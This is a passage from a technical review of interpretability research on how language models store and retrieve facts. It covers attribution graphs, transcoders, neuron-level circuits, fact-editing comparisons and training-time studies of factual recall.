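and the contributions to a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 1.2 from a Texas feature, 0.9 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.4, of which Texas supplies half.

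Pruning has to account for indirect influence too. If the Texas feature gets 80% of its own input from "Dallas", the path from Dallas through Texas to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To add up paths of every length, Ameisen and colleagues put the absolute shares in a matrix A and compute

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Their default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features using texts that activate them and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

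Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of unexplained error. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features. The completeness score gives partial credit when only some of a node's inputs are errors. One example graph from the 10-million-feature transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness.

### From Dallas to Austin

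*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku on an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly ends with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or through a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then contributed to "say Austin".

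Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

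They then replaced the state, using "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so the model must have used the state to find the capital. Because the new answer matched the inserted state, this is much better evidence of what the features represent than zeroing "Texas" would be. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention when the inserted features represented a place that was not a US state.

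A graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in the 18-layer model resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another runs from Jordan's name to features about basketball. Inhibiting the group of features at the start of either path greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had less effect on the other group.

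These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention preserves the information the heads carry but leaves out why they attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B was "1945". The graph traced the answer "B" to features marking the token after "(b)", but did not show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. On further investigation, they found three "correct answer" features that played a crucial part, probably by directing attention to that option.

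The same gap affects the French example. Yao and colleagues suspect that the relation head L7H14 triggers the mover head L14H7. If it does so by changing where L14H7 attends, an attribution graph would omit the connection. The graph would show "France" contributing to "French" without showing why the word "language" made the model attend to the country.

Lindsey and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed in their interventions, so they did not test this part of the mechanism. In the Dallas example, changing the content that the heads carried was enough to change the capital the model named. For a relation that depends on choosing the right word to attend to, the graph could omit the most important step.

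### Back to the model's own neurons

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation from the MLP's. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of this when they perturbed both the original model and its local replacement. After one layer, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. Circuits made of the model's own neurons avoid this problem, provided the neurons are interpretable and the circuits are small enough to study.

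Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage because researchers had often used the MLP's output, after its last weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before that matrix made circuits about 100 times smaller.

RelP, a better way of scoring neurons, closed most of the remaining gap. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output score in a simplified model. As in an attribution graph, the simplified model freezes attention patterns and normalization, but it also freezes part of each neuron's nonlinearity. Wherever two signals are multiplied, it halves the gradient so that no contribution counts twice. The final tests use the original model. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice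 between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. This circuit is as small as the best ones made from sparse autoencoder features.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as part of a set of 50 questions about cities, states and capitals. Their method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups much like those in Claude:

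| Group | Neurons picked | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | In one case, words ending in "un" |

None of the descriptions listed for the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas, as would be expected of a memory made of overlapping patterns. A neuron that responds mainly to Houston can still help identify Texas, and one that responds to words ending in "un" can still raise the score of "Austin".

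Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing "Texas" produced capitals of other states. Arora and colleagues chose the strength of the change separately for each group, which made these results easier to get.

Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the dataset's 50 questions. Because the same neuron affected so many states, it cannot contain the specific link between Texas and Austin. It probably supports capitals in general as answers, like the components that Chughtai and colleagues found at the last position. Arora and colleagues found a node for part of the relation, which is easier to identify than a node for one fact.

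### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons give circuits as compact as learned features do, the features may partly be copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' neurons. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output vectors both closely matched those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units because they have opposite effects on the residual stream.

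Neuron features made up 5.9% of late-layer features in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 37.1% in the largest. They accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of feature activations because they were active far more often than other features. For all but one of the transcoders, they made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes in attribution graphs.

Three further results suggest that the neuron features carry most of what a transcoder captures about the underlying MLP:

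- **Retraining.** Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features each, about 9,800 features recurred in both, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred and 10,500 were neuron features.
- **Response to small changes.** They compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about the same for its neuron features alone, and only 0.05 for the rest.
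- **Predicting the output.** They kept only the most active neurons and trained one linear correction for each layer. This preserved the model's next-token predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately.

Transcoders still had advantages in some cases. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. On a prompt asking to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoder combined groups of two to four neurons into features that responded specifically to red.

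These exceptions matter for facts because many subjects have names of several words, and the lookup seems to happen early. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were almost absent from the first layers and became common only about halfway through. Neurons and features therefore agree most in the layers where the model prepares its answer, and least around the layers where Geva and colleagues found subject enrichment. This fits the athlete study, in which Google DeepMind's team could not explain how individual neurons combined "Michael" with "Jordan".

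### Whether most neurons have one job

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, takes the case for neurons further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable. The best-known piece of that evidence was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that the two have in common.

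The essay is a self-described working hypothesis. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarizes the essay's central estimate as about 90% of neurons having one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *MIT Technology Review* covered the response, and according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

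*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), includes a test of how many neurons a model needs on each token. In a Qwen model with 4,096 neurons in each layer's active experts, keeping the 320 most active raised the loss by only 2.9%. When inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, a complete circuit in a large model may contain too many neurons for a person to follow.

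In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

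This neuron responds to both software and the Bible, but its output serves a single function. It also shows that a neuron can be interpretable without holding a fact. Its output vector is the same in both cases, so the link between the Gospel and its author must depend partly on whatever activates the neuron.

### Attribution graphs before and after an edit

One way to find the features associated with a particular fact is to edit that fact in the model and see which parts of the attribution graph change. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) did this in Gemma 2 2B, editing one fact at a time with MEMIT, which spreads a change over several MLP layers. They built attribution graphs before and after each edit with the same transcoder.

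Friedman and Song looked for features that appeared or disappeared after an edit, but at first this selected far too many. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the average edited graph counted as new. They therefore measured how much features changed on prompts about other subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, and used the 99th percentile of those changes as the minimum for selecting a feature. This left 14.0% of the nodes on the new side and 3.2% on the old side. They ranked nodes mainly by how much their influence on the answer had changed.

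When Friedman and Song edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, the features that disappeared included ones for French landmarks and the French Revolution, and the new ones included features for ancient Rome and the papacy. Other features, which had no clear meaning, recurred across about a dozen unrelated edits. Friedman and Song suspect that these reflect the editing method rather than the fact.

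#### Patching the selected features

Friedman and Song tested whether the selected features affect the answer by changing groups of features at once in the unedited model. They compared the top 5% of their ranking with the same number of nodes from the top of a plain influence ranking, which orders nodes by their influence on the answer in a single graph. The table gives the change in the answer's logit, relative to the average logit, over 24 edits.

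| Test | Circuit-Diff features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no minimum change | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, with the minimum | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no minimum change | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, with the minimum | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing graphs helped find features that promote the new answer, but had little or no advantage for suppressing the old one. For single features, the influence ranking did better in most comparisons. A researcher may therefore not need to edit the fact to find what supports "Paris" in the original model.

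#### What the edited graph leaves unexplained

The transcoder also became less reliable on the edited fact. In 20 trials, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, while the completeness score fell by about 0.06. Neither changed much for other subjects. This makes sense because the transcoder learned to imitate the original MLPs, so anything the new weights add has to enter the graph as error, which later features may then respond to. Fine-tuning the transcoder on the edited model did not restore the score.

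In the Eiffel Tower example, the new features were mainly at the last token of the subject in layers 7 to 10, which are within the range MEMIT had changed, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. The features at the subject therefore reflect where Friedman and Song made the edit, and are not evidence of where the model originally stored "Paris".

The features that disappeared were mostly in layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, where the model had been preparing to output "Paris", and at the words "in the". If the edit had erased the old fact from the early MLPs, many features at the subject would probably have disappeared too. They were not among the main changes, which suggests that much of the old information survived. This fits the evidence that edits tend to override facts rather than erase them. Two other edits gave a similar pattern.

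Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous information. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### When an MLP memory becomes part of a circuit

Geva and colleagues' key-value memory translates directly into a circuit made of neurons. Each entry in the memory is a node with a key k and a value v. Leaving out normalization and the extra input weights of newer MLPs, the contribution of neuron s to a later neuron t at the same position is

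edge(s→t) = a_s · (v_s · k_t)

The edge is strong if s is active and its value resembles the key of t. If an attention head carries the signal from another position with attention weight α, the edge becomes

edge(s→t) = a_s · α · (v_s W_OV · k_t)

In this form, the localized-memory and circuit views are largely compatible. The keys and values are in MLP weights, as in the localized-memory view, and the answer depends on a chain of them that attention heads help connect, as in the circuit view.

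A fact still need not have its own node. In the neuron circuit for Dallas, the "Texas" neurons could serve other questions about Texas, and the "say a capital" neuron works for many states. The link to Austin depends on how these neurons act together. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts through several paths. The neurons on those paths mostly represented related concepts, so the researchers could follow the recall even though no single neuron contained the fact. This supports Hochman and colleagues' claim that facts are distributed, and it describes the distributed parts more specifically than "a set of layers".

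The second edge formula also doesn't settle the argument about attention, because W_OV is part of the edge. If a head's own weights turn "France" into "French", the graph shows a strong connection between two MLP nodes and no node for the head. A head that only copies "French" from an enriched state can produce an equally strong connection. These graphs can therefore make facts look more concentrated in MLPs than they are. Ameisen and colleagues suggest also training interpretable replacements for attention layers, which would give the heads' contributions their own nodes.

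## How new facts enter a circuit during training

Most of the evidence so far comes from fully trained models, in which storage and retrieval already work together. Studying a model during training is another way to separate them. If storage and retrieval depend on different weights or different training data, a model should sometimes store a fact it cannot retrieve, or develop the mechanism for retrieving facts before it has been trained on them.

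### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, a model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies over 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

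To find out why, they trained linear classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the hidden state at different points in the text. In the single-biography model, a classifier predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer appeared, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five shuffled biographies, accuracy was near 100% as soon as the person's name had appeared. The single-biography model had apparently stored the employer as a value whose key was the whole preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than the name alone. The classifiers do not show whether MLPs or attention heads stored the association.

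A model can also lose access to facts it could once retrieve. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) proves that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can teach a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic answer, even when its weights encode the correct answer.

### Attention patterns form before the facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the opposite case, in which a model learns how to retrieve facts before it has stored many. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on similar biographies. The models quickly learned which answers were common, then plateaued for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals.

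To see what changed during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at many points in training. They then trained new models from scratch, each with one set of saved patterns in place of its own. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and with patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. They explain that until attention heads attend from the answer to the name, a wrong answer produces little useful training signal at the name, where the MLPs would store the fact.

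When the model was fine-tuned on new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns hardly changed. A small MLP with no attention layers showed the same kind of forgetting, so the researchers attribute the loss mainly to overwritten MLP memories. This supports the localized-memory view, but the matrices that determine what the heads copy could also have changed, since attention patterns show only where heads attend.

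### Circuits at successive checkpoints

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou and colleagues followed whole circuits through training. They continued training four pre-trained models on biographies of 50,000 people, each with an invented birth date, city, major, university and company. Four-fifths of the people were also invented, and the rest were real celebrities. Each person appeared 2.7 times on average and at most 27 times.

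At successive checkpoints, the researchers scored every edge with EAP-IG on prompts about cities, majors and companies, and kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges. To measure how concentrated each circuit was, they converted the absolute scores into shares and computed the entropy:

P(e) = |S(e)| / Σ_e′ |S(e′)|

H = −Σ_e P(e) log P(e)

Suppose a circuit has three edges with scores of 2, −1 and 1. The absolute scores sum to 4, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is

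H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5

If training raises the first score to 8, the shares become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and H falls to about 0.92. Multiplying every score by ten would leave H unchanged, so entropy measures how evenly importance is spread among the edges and doesn't measure how well the circuit works.

Entropy fell in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly. The circuits also shared more edges with the final circuit over time, and this increase slowed at about the same point. Ou and colleagues call the period before the turning point "formation" and the period after it "optimization".

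| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Turning point | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 8,000 | 25% | Epoch 7 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 20,000 | 9% | Epoch 4 | 15 |
| TinyLlama | 50,000 | 7% | Epoch 1 | 10 |
| Phi-1.5 | 50,000 | 6% | Epoch 1 | 7 |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data. GPT-2 Medium has 231,877 edges here rather than 80,965 because this graph has separate edges into each head's queries, keys and values.)

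During the formation phase in the GPT-2 models, the number of mover heads rose from almost none and the number of relation heads fell, mostly in the middle-to-deep layers. Those layers also supplied more of the circuit's edges. After the turning point, the circuits' layout was fairly stable, but their scores kept rising. The researchers conclude that deeper layers first learn to extract attributes, and lower layers then enrich their representations of the subjects.

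One experiment in GPT-2 Small tested how much the layout matters. It took the sets of edges selected at four checkpoints, two before the turning point and two after it, and ran each set with the model's weights from every stage of training. All four layouts improved only during optimization, and by the end the two later ones scored on average 54% higher on Hit@10 than the two earlier ones.

Because these comparisons use the same weights, the difference must come from which edges each circuit includes. But the early layouts also improved while their edges stayed fixed, so the model must have learned something inside the heads and MLPs. This suggests that new facts enter the weights of a circuit's nodes, while the layout affects how well the model can use them. This is compatible with MLP storage, but the nodes are too large to tell whether the facts went into MLPs or heads.

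The models learned new facts about celebrities faster than facts about invented people. A celebrity's name already produces a distinctive internal state, but a model must learn to recognize an invented name such as "Liora Shane Driscoll" before it can associate facts with it. The faster learning may come from already having this internal state to use as a lookup key, or from existing connections for retrieving facts about the celebrity.

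The model recalled facts that appeared more often more easily, but apparently not because they had better circuits. When tested on frequently mentioned people, circuits found using people mentioned once worked about as well as circuits found using the frequently mentioned people. The researchers conclude that the same circuits can serve both groups and that the model represents the rare facts less well.

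### What the edge budgets leave uncertain

Ou and colleagues chose the number of edges so that a circuit would reach over 70% of the full model's performance. Up to 30% of that performance could therefore depend on connections outside the circuit, including alternative paths to the same fact. They kept the number of edges fixed during training, so the experiment could not show whether a circuit grew or shrank.

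A more serious problem is that edge scores from early in training may be mostly noise. Before a model has learned where an invented person lives, it should be no more likely to predict the right city than the one in the comparison prompt, so reaching 70% of its performance means very little. Noisy scores would tend to be spread out and to agree poorly with the final circuit, even if the model's retrieval routes never changed. They could also explain part of the 54% difference. Tracking circuits for real facts the model had already learned before the new training could test this.

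The rise in mover heads has a similar weakness. A head counts as a mover only if it affects the answer mainly through the subject. Until the model has stored something about an invented person, such a head has little to extract, so few heads could qualify. The researchers also inferred the enrichment in lower layers only indirectly, from rising performance and logit-lens readings at the last token.

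The data and model sizes also limit the conclusions. Each biography contains the same five kinds of fact, written from a limited set of templates, and no model has more than 1.3 billion parameters. Ordinary text links subjects to facts in far more ways, so circuits learned from it might not stabilize as neatly.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) reports no such settling in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on updated versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles. The circuit for naming a country's head of state lost much of its overlap with the original circuit in the first epoch and kept changing through all ten. The model repeatedly learned and forgot facts. However, the researchers trained only additions to the query and value matrices, leaving the MLP weights fixed. If models normally store new facts in MLPs, this restriction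 could have caused the instability.

### Where fine-tuning puts a new fact

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) looked for the weights that hold a new fact. They estimated how much each component's fine-tuned weights would help if inserted alone into the original model. After OLMo-7b learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it could also infer that people in his city speak Japanese. For this inference, the important changes were in early-to-middle MLPs at the tokens of his name. Other components, in which fine-tuning had made no important changes, supplied the link from Tokyo to Japanese.

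When the new fact was the second step, such as who the mayor of Tokyo is, the important changes were in late MLPs at the last token. Fine-tuning only early layers helped when the new fact was the first step but not when it was the second, and fine-tuning only late layers had the opposite effect. The model therefore learned the fact in more than one place, and each copy was useful for different questions. This is evidence that MLPs store facts, though not in a single location, and that the rest of the circuit has a separate role in using them.

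The model also has to learn the components that perform the inference. In another experiment, it failed to generalize when all the facts came after their implications in training. Feng and colleagues think the model needs to learn some facts before training on their implications, so that it can learn to connect the two.

### Facts that large models encode but cannot recall

The gap also appears in models trained on ordinary text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues compared the facts that models could supply when given the original context with those they could also recall without it. They sampled eight answers to each question and counted the question as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right.

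Scale mainly improved encoding. From the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to the largest, with 27 billion, the share of facts the model failed to encode fell from 85% to 23%. Meanwhile, facts that it encoded but could not recall directly became more common, reaching 40%. In Gemini 3 Pro, rarity affected recall much more than encoding:

| Facts from | Encoded | Recalled directly, if encoded |
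|---|---|---|
| The most-viewed fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| The least-viewed fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the article had introduced the two entities, but this disadvantage disappeared when they could choose from a list of answers. Intermediate reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that reasoning-optimized models could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of facts they had not encoded. In a related result, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that recognition and recall of a fact emerge at different points in training.

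On the localized-memory view, these failures could mean that the question does not produce the key needed to retrieve the fact from an MLP layer. On the circuit view, the model could lack a working circuit for that question, even though another circuit recalls the fact when given the original text. The results fit both explanations because Calderon and colleagues measured only the answers and did not examine the model's components. The results do show that a circuit search or causal trace on one prompt cannot establish how accessible the fact is with other prompts.

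### Learning to retrieve before learning the fact

A behavioural gap in a finished model could have many causes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, created one deliberately by training two copies of Pythia-410M in two stages:

1. Both copies learned 1,000 invented capitals. One saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B."
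2. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements.

The table shows the share of exact answers on 300 of the new capitals, averaged over eight runs.

| Prompt | Statements only in stage 1 | Five forms in stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

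Since the second stage was identical, the differences must come from what the models learned before they were trained on the new facts. Training the statement-only model four times as long on those facts left its score on the list form at zero. Earlier practice with currencies instead of capitals raised the list-form score to 90.0%, and practice with deliberately wrong capitals raised it to 63.9%. The model had therefore learned a way of retrieving that it could apply to other facts and even to another relation, though the last row shows that this skill had limits.

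In the statement-only model, Jang and colleagues also replaced the hidden state at the end of the failing list prompt with the state from the end of a statement. At layer 4, this raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A state from a statement about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, so the inserted state was not supplying the answer. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect.

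The prompts "- Capital of X:" and "- Capital of X is" are identical up to and including the country's name, so the model's states there must be identical too. Yet the statement-only model scored 0% with the colon and 94.8% with "is". Whatever the early MLPs had recalled about the country was equally available in both cases, so this comparison also shows that the failure arose at the end of the prompt.

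This result supports the circuit view because it is good evidence that the model needs more than the memory at the subject to answer. It does not show that attention heads store the capital. The result is also consistent with the localized-memory view, since early MLPs may store the fact while later components fail to extract it, or late MLPs may store it under a key that depends on the end of the prompt.

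A final experiment suggests that storage and retrieval are not fully independent either. While the statement-only model learned the new capitals, Jang and colleagues shifted its state just before each answer towards the states produced by other forms of request. They then tested the model without the shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after training with random shifts and 2.4% after training with none. The training sentences were the same in each case, and the shifts had not used that form of request. At least part of what the model learned with each fact therefore depended on its state just before the answer.

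The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 60.3% on the list form even after training only on statements, probably because its pre-training had included similar forms. Such pre-training may also explain why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in much larger models. Their phrasings were also all complete questions, which differ from each other less than a sentence differs from a list entry.

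One could test where the statement-only model stored the new capitals by applying its second-stage weight changes to the five-form model before the five-form model learns those capitals, using grafts like those of Nief and colleagues. If the changes to the early MLPs alone let the five-form model answer the list form, the early MLPs held the facts and the statement-only model lacked only a way to retrieve them. If changes to the late MLPs or attention weights were also needed, part of each fact would lie in the components that respond to the end of the prompt.
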